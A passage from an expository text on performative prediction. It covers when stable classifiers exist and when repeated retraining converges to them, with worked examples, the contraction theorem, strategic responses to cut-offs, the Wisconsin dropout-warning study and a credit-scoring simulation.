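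Step 1 of the proof also needs a condition that Perdomo and colleagues do not state. Keeping all records within a bounded range is enough, because a tiny group of extreme records then cannot dominate the average loss. Without some such condition, the theorem can fail. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and a candidate θ' has loss θ'² − 2θ'z². The best candidate is the mean of z², or 1 if the mean is larger. For θ below 1/2, write a = 1/2 − θ, and let a share a² of the records equal 1/a while the rest equal 0. For θ from 1/2 upwards, let every record be 0. D(θ) changes by at most 3 units of Wasserstein-1 distance per unit of θ, because the share of extreme records shrinks faster than their size grows. But the mean of z² is a² × 1/a² = 1 for every θ below 1/2, and then it drops to 0. Retraining therefore gives 1 when θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so no classifier is stable.

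### What goes wrong without each condition

Among the conditions for existence, continuity of the response has attracted the most attention. Suppose a school predicts the same dropout risk θ for a group of similar students and helps them if θ is at least 1/2. If the help always works and they would all drop out without it, the outcome is 0 (staying) when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 (dropping out) otherwise. Perdomo and colleagues use this discontinuous response, without the school example, to show that a stable classifier may not exist. With squared loss, a prediction of 1 leads to help and an outcome of 0, so retraining gives a prediction of 0. That leads to no help and an outcome of 1, so retraining keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

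No prediction is close to stable here. If θ is at least 1/2, the outcome is 0, and switching to a prediction of 0 would reduce the loss on the current data by θ². If θ is below 1/2, the outcome is 1, and switching to a prediction of 1 would reduce the loss by (1 − θ)². The stability gap is therefore at least 1/4 everywhere. There is still an optimal prediction, θ = 1/2, with a performative risk of 1/4. It is just high enough to trigger the help, and any higher prediction would be further from the outcome of 0.

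Whether a jump can prevent a stable classifier from existing depends on its direction. The school's warning is self-negating, so the response drops from above the diagonal to below it. In one dimension, if a higher prediction always leads to a higher or equal best fit, G can only jump upwards. G starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1, and an upward jump cannot take it from above the diagonal to below, so G must meet the diagonal somewhere and a stable classifier exists. This applies to a lender whose warnings raise default rates if its classifier has only one parameter.

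A stable value may not exist if the parameters are unbounded. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which θ can be any real number and the outcome is always θ + 1. Under squared loss, each round of retraining raises θ by one, so no value is stable. Capping θ at 10 makes 10 stable, because the outcome is then 11 and 10 is the closest allowed prediction. But that prediction is still wrong by 1, and a different cap would give a different stable value. The set of allowed parameters, Θ, must also include its boundary. If the outcome is (1 + θ)/2, the only possible stable value is 1, so none exists if Θ contains every number from 0 up to but not including 1.

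When the loss is convex, any value between two best candidates is also a best candidate. Farina and Perdomo's example on the interval from 0 to 1, with loss 1 − (z − θ')² and every record equal to the deployed θ, has no stable classifier because its loss is not convex. The data respond continuously to θ, but the loss is lowest for the candidate farthest from the data. The best candidate is therefore 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 if θ is above 1/2. At θ = 1/2, 0 and 1 tie for best, but the values between them are worse, unlike in the example with loss yθ. Step 3 of the proof fails, and the graph of G jumps from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

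A gap in Θ can similarly prevent a stable classifier from existing. If the outcome is 1 − θ and Θ contains only 0 and 1, each value leads to the other, so neither is stable. The full interval [0, 1] would contain the stable value 1/2.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The coin example that allowed only 0.2 and 0.3 had a stable classifier despite the gap between them, and a problem with a discontinuous response or a non-convex loss can have one too.

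### Do cut-offs make the response discontinuous?

Many institutions turn a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision, so Farina and Perdomo argue that discontinuous distribution maps commonly arise in practice. They cite public schools in Wisconsin as an example. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence, from an evaluation of the state's Dropout Early Warning System.

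The system, launched in 2012, estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. The state trained new models every year on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The system put an error band of about 0.03 on either side of each estimate and compared the band with a cut-off of 0.785. It labelled students high-risk if their whole band was below the cut-off, low-risk if their whole band was above it, and moderate otherwise. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first.

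Two students with almost identical scores could therefore receive different labels. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used this in a regression discontinuity design, which fits a line to graduation rates on each side of a cut-off and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They included students who scored within 0.01 of the relevant cut-off and whose districts logged on to the system at least once a year.

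| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates have the sign one would expect if warnings lead to useful help. But both intervals include zero, so the evidence for a jump is only suggestive. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as having shown a jump, which overstates the evidence. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a large effect. If the effect is small, one reason may be that a label did not come with any particular treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

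Even a clear jump at the cut-off wouldn't by itself make the distribution map discontinuous. The Wisconsin study estimates how the label changes a student's chance of graduating, whereas the existence theorem concerns how the whole population's data change with the model's parameters. If scores are spread out, a small change in the parameters moves only a few students across the cut-off. In Wisconsin, 1,888 students scored within a 0.02-wide window around the boundary between moderate and high risk. If their scores were spread evenly, shifting every score by 0.001 would change about 94 students' labels. With an effect of 4.8 percentage points, this would change the number of graduates by four or five in the four cohorts studied, which had roughly 215,000 students in total.

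Spreading out the scores is enough to bring back a stable classifier in the school example. Let each student's predicted risk be θ + u, where θ is between 0.1 and 0.9 and u is a fixed personal adjustment, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The school still helps everyone whose predicted risk is at least 1/2, and the help still always works. For θ between 0.4 and 0.6, the share of students who get no help and drop out is

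(0.6 − θ)/0.2.

Under squared loss, the best new θ is this share, or the nearest allowed value, because the adjustments average out to zero. Setting the share equal to θ gives a stable value of 0.5, at which half the students get help. Each student still faces a hard cut-off, but the population responds continuously. However, retraining does not converge to the stable value. Starting from 0.51, θ moves to 0.45, 0.75 and 0.1, then alternates between 0.9 and 0.1.

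A cut-off produces a discontinuous map if many people share exactly the same score, because they all cross the cut-off together. This can happen when a model uses only a few yes-or-no features. The map can also be discontinuous when scores jump as the parameters change. Farina and Perdomo's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every decision made with a cut-off.

### People who aim for the cut-off

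People may also change their features to reach a cut-off. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies the standard model of this behaviour. An institution accepts everyone with a score of at least θ. People know θ exactly, value acceptance at a fixed amount, and incur a cost that increases with how far they move their score. Anyone who moves therefore moves exactly to θ, because going further would increase the cost without adding any benefit. This leaves a cluster of people at θ and no one just below it.

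This model's predictions about stability can change if even a small share of people do not follow it. Suppose a randomly chosen share p of people never change their scores and the rest follow the model. The institution minimises its error rate, and people with higher original scores are more likely to be qualified. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if p is strictly between 0 and 1, no threshold is even locally stable, meaning that none is a local minimum or stationary point of the error rate on the data it induces. Such thresholds exist if everyone is strategic or if nobody is.

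To see why, let θ* be the threshold at which exactly half the people are qualified when nobody changes their score. Suppose the institution sets θ above θ*. Only people who never change their score remain just below θ. Those between θ* and θ are more likely than not to be qualified, so the institution can reduce its errors by lowering the threshold to accept them. If it instead sets θ at or below θ*, the people clustered at θ came from below it and are mostly unqualified, so the institution can reduce its errors by raising the threshold slightly to reject them all. No threshold is therefore stable. If everyone is strategic, however, nobody remains just below θ, and the institution gains nothing by lowering the threshold slightly.

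Retraining alternates between θ* and a higher threshold. In simulations with 100,000 people, Jagadeesan and colleagues found that the threshold oscillated substantially even when almost everyone was strategic.

Stability fails here because the loss does not meet the condition in the general theorem. An error count is neither convex nor continuous, and it changes abruptly when a threshold moves just past a cluster. The distribution map D can still be continuous. Suppose the cost of moving is proportional to distance and the original scores are spread out. If the threshold rises by 0.01, most of the people in the cluster move up by 0.01 with it, and a few at the lower end give up. The average record moves only slightly, so D is continuous in Wasserstein distance. Jagadeesan and colleagues give another example in which finite sensitivity does not guarantee a stable classifier for this loss.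 The general theorem would cover an institution that faced the same people but trained with a continuous, convex loss, provided that its parameters and records were bounded and its cut-off moved continuously with its parameters.

Real populations do not usually cluster as the model predicts. Jagadeesan and colleagues collect several examples:

- Credit scores in a 2003 dataset had a smooth distribution, even though lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans.
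- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews. A 2012 study by Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found no significant jump in the distribution of ratings at the rounding thresholds.
- Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did cluster just above the pass marks, because teachers adjusted them during grading. After the state reformed grading, the clusters disappeared.

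The credit data are the weakest of these examples, because lenders use different cut-offs and consider more than the score. The exam data show that clusters form when someone knows the cut-off and controls the score exactly, but most people lack that control. In the Kenyan experiment described earlier, participants who saw the scoring rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts.

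### How noise restores continuity

Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which people respond imperfectly. Each person acts as if the threshold were θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Some people overshoot the real threshold and others fall short, which spreads out the cluster and fills the empty stretch. Changing θ then shifts the data distribution by at most 1/(2σ) per unit of θ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under two distributions. For threshold classifiers, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a locally stable classifier exists for any positive σ, and that under mild conditions one still exists when some people never change their scores.

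This guarantee is weaker than full stability because a locally stable threshold only has to be a stationary point or a local minimum. A distant threshold might still have a lower error rate on the same data. Full stability would again require something like a convex loss.

An institution can also add noise to its own decisions. For example, the school that predicts the same risk θ for every student in a group could offer help by lottery, with the chance of receiving help rising linearly from 0 at a predicted risk of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. Between these values, the expected share of dropouts is again (0.6 − θ)/0.2, so 0.5 is stable. However, students with identical predictions then receive different treatment. Farina and Perdomo instead randomise the choice of classifier, which gives a stable mixture without assuming continuity.

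Any amount of noise in the lottery is enough for a stable prediction to exist. If the school spreads the lottery over a range of width w around 1/2, the expected outcome falls by 1/w per unit of θ within that range and equals θ at θ = 1/2. The response becomes steeper as w shrinks. Raising the prediction by 0.01 lowers the dropout rate by 0.05 at w = 0.2, and by 0.5 at w = 0.02. Although a stable prediction exists, a school that retrains on these outcomes will overshoot it by more each time.

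## When is there exactly one, and does retraining reach it?

The school with the narrow lottery had a stable prediction, but retraining kept moving away from it. Perdomo and colleagues show that this cannot happen when people respond weakly enough to the classifier, relative to the curvature of the loss. There is then exactly one stable classifier, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

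### The contraction theorem

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues takes a closed convex set Θ of allowed classifiers and makes three further assumptions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters on every record.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit change in the record.
- The distribution map has sensitivity L, so W₁(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ L‖θ − θ'‖.

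Write ρ = Lβ/γ. Then for any two deployed classifiers θ and θ',

‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ'‖.

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two classifiers closer together, and mathematicians call G a contraction. Exactly one classifier θ_S is then stable. A lender who starts from θ₀ and retrains t times arrives at a classifier θ_t with

‖θ_t − θ_S‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖.

The distance shrinks by at least the same factor in every round. The optimisation term for this is "linear" convergence, which is unrelated to a linear response.

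Suppose a forecaster predicts an outcome y with a single number θ, under the squared loss (y − θ)². After θ is deployed, the mean outcome is 0.5θ + 0.2. The mean minimizes this loss, so G(θ) = 0.5θ + 0.2 and the stable value is 0.4. The gradient of the loss is 2(θ − y), which changes at a rate of 2 in both θ and y, so β and γ are both 2. With L = 0.5, ρ is 0.5.

| Retraining steps | Deployed θ | Mean outcome | Distance from 0.4 |
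|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.3875 | 0.39375 | 0.0125 |

The distance halves with each retraining, matching the bound. If the mean outcome were 0.6 − 0.5θ instead, the stable value would still be 0.4 and the distances would be the same, but retraining would alternate between overshooting and undershooting it, giving 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125.

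Convergence can be slow when ρ is close to 1. Cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes up to 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 66 at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99. In the last two cases, a lender that retrains once a year would hardly notice its classifier converging.

### Wasserstein-1 distance

Measuring how strongly a population responds requires a distance between populations. In the example above, suppose the outcome y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Among 100 borrowers, deploying θ = 0.2 leads to 30 defaults and deploying θ = 0.4 leads to 40. The smallest change that turns the first population into the second moves ten borrowers from 0 to 1. Each of them moves a distance of 1, so the average over all 100 borrowers is 0.1, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance. The classifier changed by 0.2, so the population moved by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 per unit of θ, and this rate is L.

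With more varied records, there are several ways to match the old population to the new one. If two applicants' debts are $1,000 and $3,000 under one classifier and $2,000 and $4,000 under another, matching $1,000 with $2,000 and $3,000 with $4,000 gives an average move of $1,000. Matching $1,000 with $4,000 and $3,000 with $2,000 gives an average of $2,000. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest possible average, here $1,000.

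The Wasserstein-1 distance suits the theorem because it is small when every data point moves only a little. Suppose all debts are multiples of ten dollars and each one rises by a dollar. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new debts is then one dollar. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because no old debt level remains, even though the change would barely affect a smooth loss.

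The proof uses the fact that if a function of the record changes by at most k per unit of movement in the record, then its averages over two populations differ by at most k times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the populations.

### Why retraining contracts

Let θ and θ' be two deployed classifiers, and let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ') be their replacements. Let f be the expected loss on the data that θ induced, and f' the expected loss on the data that θ' induced, so a minimises f and b minimises f'.

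1. **Curvature.** Strong convexity gives f(a) ≥ f(b) + ∇f(b) · (a − b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖². Because a minimises f, it also gives f(b) ≥ f(a) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖². Adding the two inequalities and rearranging, ∇f(b) · (b − a) ≥ γ‖a − b‖². The further b is from a, the more steeply f rises at b.
2. **Optimality.** Since b is the best classifier on the other data, no allowed direction from b leads downhill there, so ∇f'(b) · (b − a) ≤ 0.
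3. **Response.** Subtracting, (∇f(b) − ∇f'(b)) · (b − a) ≥ γ‖a − b‖². The left side is the difference between two averages of one function of the record, ∇ℓ(z; b) · (b − a). By smoothness, this function changes by at most β‖a − b‖ per unit of movement in z, and the two populations are at most L‖θ − θ'‖ apart. So the left side is at most Lβ‖a − b‖‖θ − θ'‖.
4. **Result.** Dividing γ‖a − b‖² ≤ Lβ‖a − b‖‖θ − θ'‖ by γ‖a − b‖ gives ‖a − b‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ'‖. If a = b, there is nothing to prove.

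When the deployed classifier changes from θ to θ', the resulting change in the data shifts the gradient of the expected loss by at most Lβ‖θ − θ'‖. If the loss is γ-strongly convex, its minimizer moves by at most Lβ‖θ − θ'‖/γ.

When ρ < 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that there is exactly one stable classifier and that retraining converges to it. Any two stable classifiers θ and θ' satisfy ‖θ − θ'‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ'‖, so they must be equal. Successive retraining steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite and the sequence converges to a point of Θ, which is the stable classifier. Unlike the existence theorem based on Kakutani's result, this argument doesn't need Θ to be bounded.

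When ρ is below 1, the distance that retraining moves a deployed classifier θ also bounds how far θ is from the stable one, which is at most ‖θ − G(θ)‖/(1 − ρ). In the table, retraining moves 0.35 to 0.375, so the bound is 0.025/(1 − 0.5) = 0.05, which is exactly the distance from 0.35 to the stable classifier. A lender with a reliable upper bound on ρ can therefore decide when to stop retraining.

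Step 3 uses only the part of β that concerns changes in the record. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) states the smoothness assumption in this weaker form. With that definition, ρ doesn't depend on the units of the records, because measuring everything in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides L by 1,000 and multiplies β by 1,000.

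### What can happen when ρ is 1 or more

The theorem gives no guarantee when ρ ≥ 1, but retraining may still succeed, and a stable classifier can exist even if retraining fails to reach it. The following one-parameter problems all use squared loss, for which ρ = L.

| Mean outcome after deploying θ | Allowed θ | ρ | Stable values | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −θ | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | Alternates between θ and −θ |
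| θ | −1 to 1 | 1 | Every θ | Stays where it starts |
| 1 + θ | Any number | 1 | None | Rises by 1 each round |
| 1 + 2θ | Any number | 2 | −1 | Doubles its distance from −1 |
| 3θ² − 2θ³ | 0 to 1 | 1.5 | 0, 1/2 and 1 | Goes to 0 or 1, unless it starts at 1/2 |

The last row is the payment app, where retraining always settles on a stable forecast, but the starting point determines which one. From 0.4, for example, the forecast falls to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20 on its way to 0.

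Retraining can converge to a unique stable classifier even when ρ is large. Suppose the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and the average record is (0, 3θ₁). Then ρ = 3, but retraining moves (θ₁, θ₂) first to (0, 3θ₁) and then to (0, 0), where it stays. The constant ρ measures only the largest possible effect of one round, so it does not reflect how the effects of successive rounds combine.

### Why each assumption matters

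Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. The row with outcome 1 + 2θ is an instance of their example of excessive sensitivity. Their example without strong convexity is the earlier one with loss yθ and outcome sθ. Its only stable value is 0, but retraining from any other value ends up alternating between 1 and −1 forever.

This happens for every positive s, however small. At s = 0.001, the people in the data barely respond, and switching from 1 to −1 lowers the loss by only 0.002. Every classifier is nearly stable, as measured by the stability gap. Retraining still jumps from one end of the menu to the other, because a loss without curvature doesn't penalise large moves that bring tiny gains.

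The example without smoothness has a loss with a sharp bend,

C max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²,

where C is a large constant and each outcome is Lθ. With L = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 40, retraining from θ = 2 leads to −5 and then back to 2. There is a stable value at 0.2, but this cycle never gets near it. The bend is not the only culprit here. Rounding it off would make the loss smooth, but a large C makes the gradient very responsive to the data, and each round of retraining near 0.2 would still multiply the distance by four.

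### Adding curvature with a penalty

A penalty on large parameters can supply the missing curvature. If we add (γ/2)θ² to the loss yθ, retraining from θ gives −sθ/γ whenever that value is allowed. With s = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, retraining from 0.1 gives −0.05, then 0.025, and so on towards 0, so the penalty ends the cycle and leaves the stable value at 0.

Usually, though, a penalty moves it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) derives the exact effect for a linear response and a model flexible enough to fit each type of applicant separately. Let people with features x have a mean outcome of m(x) + s(x)f(x), where f(x) is the deployed prediction for them, and add λf(x)² to the squared loss. Each round then multiplies the error for these people by s(x)/(1 + λ), and their predictions approach

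m(x)/(1 + λ − s(x)),

provided that the factor lies between −1 and 1. In the example with m = 0.2 and s = 0.5, a penalty of λ = 0.25 lowers the factor from 0.5 to 0.4 but moves the limit from 0.4 to 0.267. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that forcing ρ below 1 in this way may eliminate the equilibria that one actually wanted to find.

The formula also shows that groups can converge at very different speeds. After ten rounds without a penalty, the error is 0.1% of its original size for a group with s = 0.5 and 35% for a group with s = 0.9. The lender can estimate a group's s by dividing the latest change in the group's prediction by the previous change and multiplying by 1 + λ. In the first table, θ rose by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which gives s = 0.5. This estimate works only if the response is linear and the population is otherwise unchanged.

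### Can retraining be faster than ρ?

Retraining's convergence rate of ρ per round can't be improved in general. Khorsandi and colleagues prove this with the loss (γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖² and records z drawn from a normal distribution with mean Lθ. The best fit is β/γ times the mean record, so each round replaces θ with (Lβ/γ)θ = ρθ. The distance from the stable value 0 is therefore multiplied by exactly ρ each round, for any β and γ. A better general rate would need stronger assumptions or a different algorithm.

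Khorsandi and colleagues also study an algorithm that trains on a weighted combination of data from all past rounds. It has the same stable classifiers as ordinary retraining. In the problem with outcome −θ, training on an equal mix of the last two datasets gives

next θ = −½(current θ + previous θ).

Starting from 1 and −1, the sequence continues 0, 0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and converges to 0, whereas ordinary retraining alternates forever. Old data help here by damping the overshoot, but they slow convergence when retraining approaches the stable point from one side. With outcome 0.5θ + 0.2, the same mix multiplies the distance to the stable point by about 0.64 per round in the long run, compared with 0.5 for ordinary retraining.

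Khorsandi and colleagues prove that no such weighting can guarantee a rate better than ρ/2. Their worst case has many parameters, arranged so that each round of data reveals the effect of only one more of them. In a credit simulation where rejected applicants draw new values for some features, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused. Longer histories helped less and took more memory and computing time.

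### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in the earlier credit simulation. They used data on 18,357 people from a public Kaggle dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted, and rescaled ten features to have mean 0 and variance 1. The simulated lender fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability of default, with a quadratic penalty that makes the loss strongly convex.

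Applicants can change three features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. Each feature shifts by −s times its weight, so the sensitivity L is at most s. Whether a person defaults does not change. In the simulator's code, part of the WhyNot software package, applicants start from their original features in every round, so the distribution of features depends only on the current classifier.

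Retraining converged in a few rounds when s was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, both changeable, a large s made the classifier oscillate. The experiments included strengths of 0.01 and 80. A weight of 0.05 on a changeable feature would shift everyone's value of that feature by 0.0005 standard deviations at s = 0.01 and by 4 at s = 80.

The theorem covered very little of this range. The penalty gives γ ≈ 0.054, and Perdomo and colleagues put β at 2 or more, so ρ is below 1 only if s is below about 0.027. Of the strengths they tried, only 0.01 met this condition, and even that is uncertain. Their bound on how fast the gradient changes with a record omits a term that grows with the applicant's features and the model's weights, so the true β could be larger and the guaranteed range narrower.

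The theorem is conservative partly because γ includes only the curvature from the penalty and leaves out the curvature of the logistic loss averaged over many varied records. The proof above needs only the average loss to be strongly convex, so a sharper calculation could cover more cases. The simulation cannot show where real lenders fall because, although its features are real, the researchers chose the response.

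### Small steps instead of full retraining

A lender may prefer to take one gradient step after each deployment, the repeated gradient descent described earlier. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with small steps, this converges to the unique stable classifier if L is below γ/(β + γ). Full retraining only requires L to be below γ/β. They left open whether this difference was real or an artefact of their proof.

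It was an artefact. Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, give a short proof that recovers an earlier result. With the data frozen, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most max(|1 − ηγ|, |1 − ηβ|). The movement of the data adds at most ηLβ to this factor. For small η, the total is

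1 − η(γ − Lβ),

which is below 1 exactly when ρ is. Any fixed step size below 2/(β(1 + L)) works. In the example with outcome 0.5θ + 0.2, a step size of 0.25 shrinks the distance by a factor of 0.75 per deployment, compared with 0.5 for full retraining.

Small steps can also succeed where full retraining fails. If the school with the narrow lottery retrains fully, each round multiplies its distance from the stable prediction by 50 while the prediction stays within the lottery's range. A gradient step of size 0.005 roughly halves the distance. Full retraining overshoots because the outcome moves in the opposite direction to the prediction, and a short step avoids this. Small steps do not help when the response pushes the classifier further in the direction it is already going, as with outcome 1 + 2θ.

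They also stop the cycle between 1 and −1, because with the loss yθ each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηs. However, gradient descent can still fail when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, as Farina and Perdomo note. If there are two unbounded parameters, the loss is θ · z and the average record is (θ₂, −θ₁), then the only stable point is (0, 0). Each step is at a right angle to the line from (0, 0) to θ, so it multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by √(1 + η²).

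In the credit simulation, gradient steps converged when the strength s was small, though more slowly than full retraining. None of the strengths tested satisfied the condition under which Perdomo and colleagues had proved that gradient steps converge.

### Retraining on limited data

A real lender sees a sample of borrowers rather than the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1/2 and the records do not have overly heavy tails, then with high probability, retraining on large enough samples comes within any chosen distance δ of the stable classifier and stays there. The stricter condition allows for sampling error, which outside the radius δ can be as large as the population's response and so double the effective ρ.

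The required sample size grows roughly like (1/(Lδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of entries in a record. The credit records have ten features and an outcome, so halving δ would require about 2,000 times as many records. The requirement grows this quickly because the proof requires a sample that resembles the full distribution in Wasserstein distance. Retraining itself needs far fewer records when the best fit depends only on a few averages.

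In the example with mean outcome 0.5θ + 0.2, suppose the outcomes are defaults and the lender sees 1,000 borrowers per round. Near the stable value of 0.4, the observed default rate has a standard error of about 0.015. Each round halves the previous error in θ and adds new sampling error, so θ keeps fluctuating around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.018. Running more rounds does not reduce this fluctuation. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) therefore discards the early rounds, when the starting point still affects θ, and averages the later classifiers. Averaging 100 of them here would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.003.

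Wood and colleagues similarly treat gradient steps on sampled data as exact steps plus an error. They prove bounds on the classifier's distance from the stable point that hold even if large errors are fairly common. They also let the loss and the distribution map drift over time, in which case the classifier tracks the moving stable point within a bounded distance.

### When ρ is exactly 1

At ρ = 1, retraining may not bring two classifiers closer together, but it can't move them farther apart. There may be one stable classifier, many or none, as the first three rows of the table of outcomes show, but at least one exists if Θ is bounded.

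If curvature only equals the response at one point, slightly more curvature elsewhere is enough to give exactly one stable classifier. *Second Order Splitting Dynamics for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Closed Loop Distribution* (Si, Ennaji and Fadili, 2026) proves existence and uniqueness when the curvature outweighs the response at every positive distance between two classifiers, even if the margin vanishes as the distance shrinks. For example, suppose the loss is ½(θ − y)² and deploying θ produces the outcome y = θ + 0.2. Retraining raises θ by 0.2 each round, so no value is stable. Adding θ⁴ to the loss leaves the curvature at θ = 0 unchanged, so ρ is still 1, but retraining now converges to the only stable value, about 0.37.

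When retraining cycles at ρ = 1, as with outcome −θ, other methods can still find a nearly stable classifier. Anagnostides and colleagues point to Halpern iteration, which in its standard form mixes each retrained classifier with the starting one, with less weight on the starting one over time. If θ starts at 1 and the starting classifier gets weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sequence is 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0, 1/7, and it converges to 0. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

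If the number of parameters is moderate, there is a faster method for high precision. Whenever ρ is at most 1, every stable classifier θ_S satisfies

(θ − G(θ)) · (θ − θ_S) ≥ 0.

Retraining from any θ therefore shows which side of a plane through θ contains all the stable classifiers. With one parameter, this gives the same halving search that works for a single forecast. With more parameters, the ellipsoid method repeatedly cuts away the part of Θ that the latest retraining ruled out. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and with log(1/ε). It stays bounded as ρ approaches 1, whereas the number of ordinary retraining rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ). Anagnostides and colleagues extend the method to values of ρ very slightly above 1, but prove that the problem soon becomes hard in the worst case as ρ increases further.

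## When is it reasonable to assume a linear response?

The coin forecasts, the credit simulation and most of the one-parameter examples so far assumed a linear response, in which each extra unit of θ changes the data by the same amount. Under this assumption, a lender who has seen the effects of a few classifiers can work out the effects of the others. But researchers use "linear" for two different kinds of distribution map.

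### Shifting the data or mixing it

In a location family, deploying θ moves every record by the same amount:

z = z₀ + Mθ.

Here z₀ is drawn from a fixed base distribution, and the matrix M maps parameters to shifts in z₀. If people cannot change a feature, such as their age, the row of M for that feature is zero. The sensitivity L is the largest factor by which M stretches a vector.

In a mixture-linear map, the distribution induced by an average of two classifiers is the average of the two induced distributions:

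D(aθ + (1 − a)θ') = aD(θ) + (1 − a)D(θ').

The right-hand side describes a population that takes a share a of its records from D(θ) and the rest from D(θ').

Suppose each record is a single number. The records form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when θ = 0, and the same curve around 2 when θ = 2. In a location family, θ = 1 gives one bell curve around 1. Under a mixture-linear map, θ = 1 gives two bumps, around 0 and 2, each half as high as the original curve. The mean is 1 in both cases, but 68% of the records lie between 0.5 and 1.5 in the location family, compared with 16% under the mixture-linear map. The variance is 0.25 in the location family and 1.25 under the mixture-linear map.

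The single bump fits a population in which everyone makes a medium-sized adjustment, while the two bumps fit one in which half the people make the full adjustment and half make none. No map can produce both patterns unless nobody responds, because mixing two populations with different means increases the variance, whereas shifting a population leaves it unchanged.

A yes-or-no outcome cannot follow a location family, because adding 0.1 to 0 or 1 gives a value that is neither. The map is still mixture-linear if the probability of a yes changes linearly with θ and the features stay the same, as in the coin example.

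The difference does not affect which classifiers are stable when the gradient of the loss is linear in the record, because the average gradient then depends only on the mean record. For example, the loss ½‖θ' − z‖² has the gradient θ' − z, so the best fit is the mean, and both maps give the same stable classifiers. Their performative risks still differ, because the two bumps add variance that no forecast can remove.

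Whether the response follows a location family or a mixture-linear map can matter when features move. Suppose a lender fits a straight line to predict y from one feature x, and y always equals x₀, the value of x before anyone reacted. Deploying a line with slope 0 leaves x unchanged, and deploying one with slope 2 raises everyone's x by 2. Now the lender deploys slope 1. In the location family, everyone's x rises by 1, and refitting changes only the intercept. Under the mixture-linear map, half the people raise x by 2 and the rest do nothing, so x predicts y less well and the refitted slope is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A slope of 1 can therefore be stable in the location family but not under the mixture-linear map.

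Some theorems need only a weaker property, mixture dominance, which both kinds of map can satisfy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it as a stochastic dominance condition. It requires that the expected loss of any fixed classifier be no higher on D(aθ + (1 − a)θ') than on the mixture of D(θ) and D(θ') with weights a and 1 − a. Mixture-linear maps satisfy it with equality. Location families satisfy it if the loss is convex in the record, as squared error is for a single outcome.

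### Why quadratic costs produce an exact shift

The main theoretical argument for location families comes from strategic behaviour. In the credit simulation, applicants weigh a lower default score against a quadratic cost of changing their features, so each moves from x to exactly x − sθ, where s is larger when features are easier to change. Because the shift −sθ is the same for every x, the result is a location family. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, use the opposite case, in which people want a high score and move by +sθ.

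The best move is linear in θ because each unit of change brings the same benefit, while the cost of the next unit rises in proportion to the distance already moved. It can stay linear when changing one feature lowers the cost of changing another. If the cost of a change d is ½d · Cd for a symmetric positive definite matrix C, the best move is −C⁻¹θ.

Everyone must also have the same s. If s varies, each person and the mean still respond linearly, but people with a large s move further than others, which can change the spread of the data as well as its centre. The Kenyan participants differed widely in how much they changed their phone use, which suggests that such variation is common.

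### What breaks the linear response

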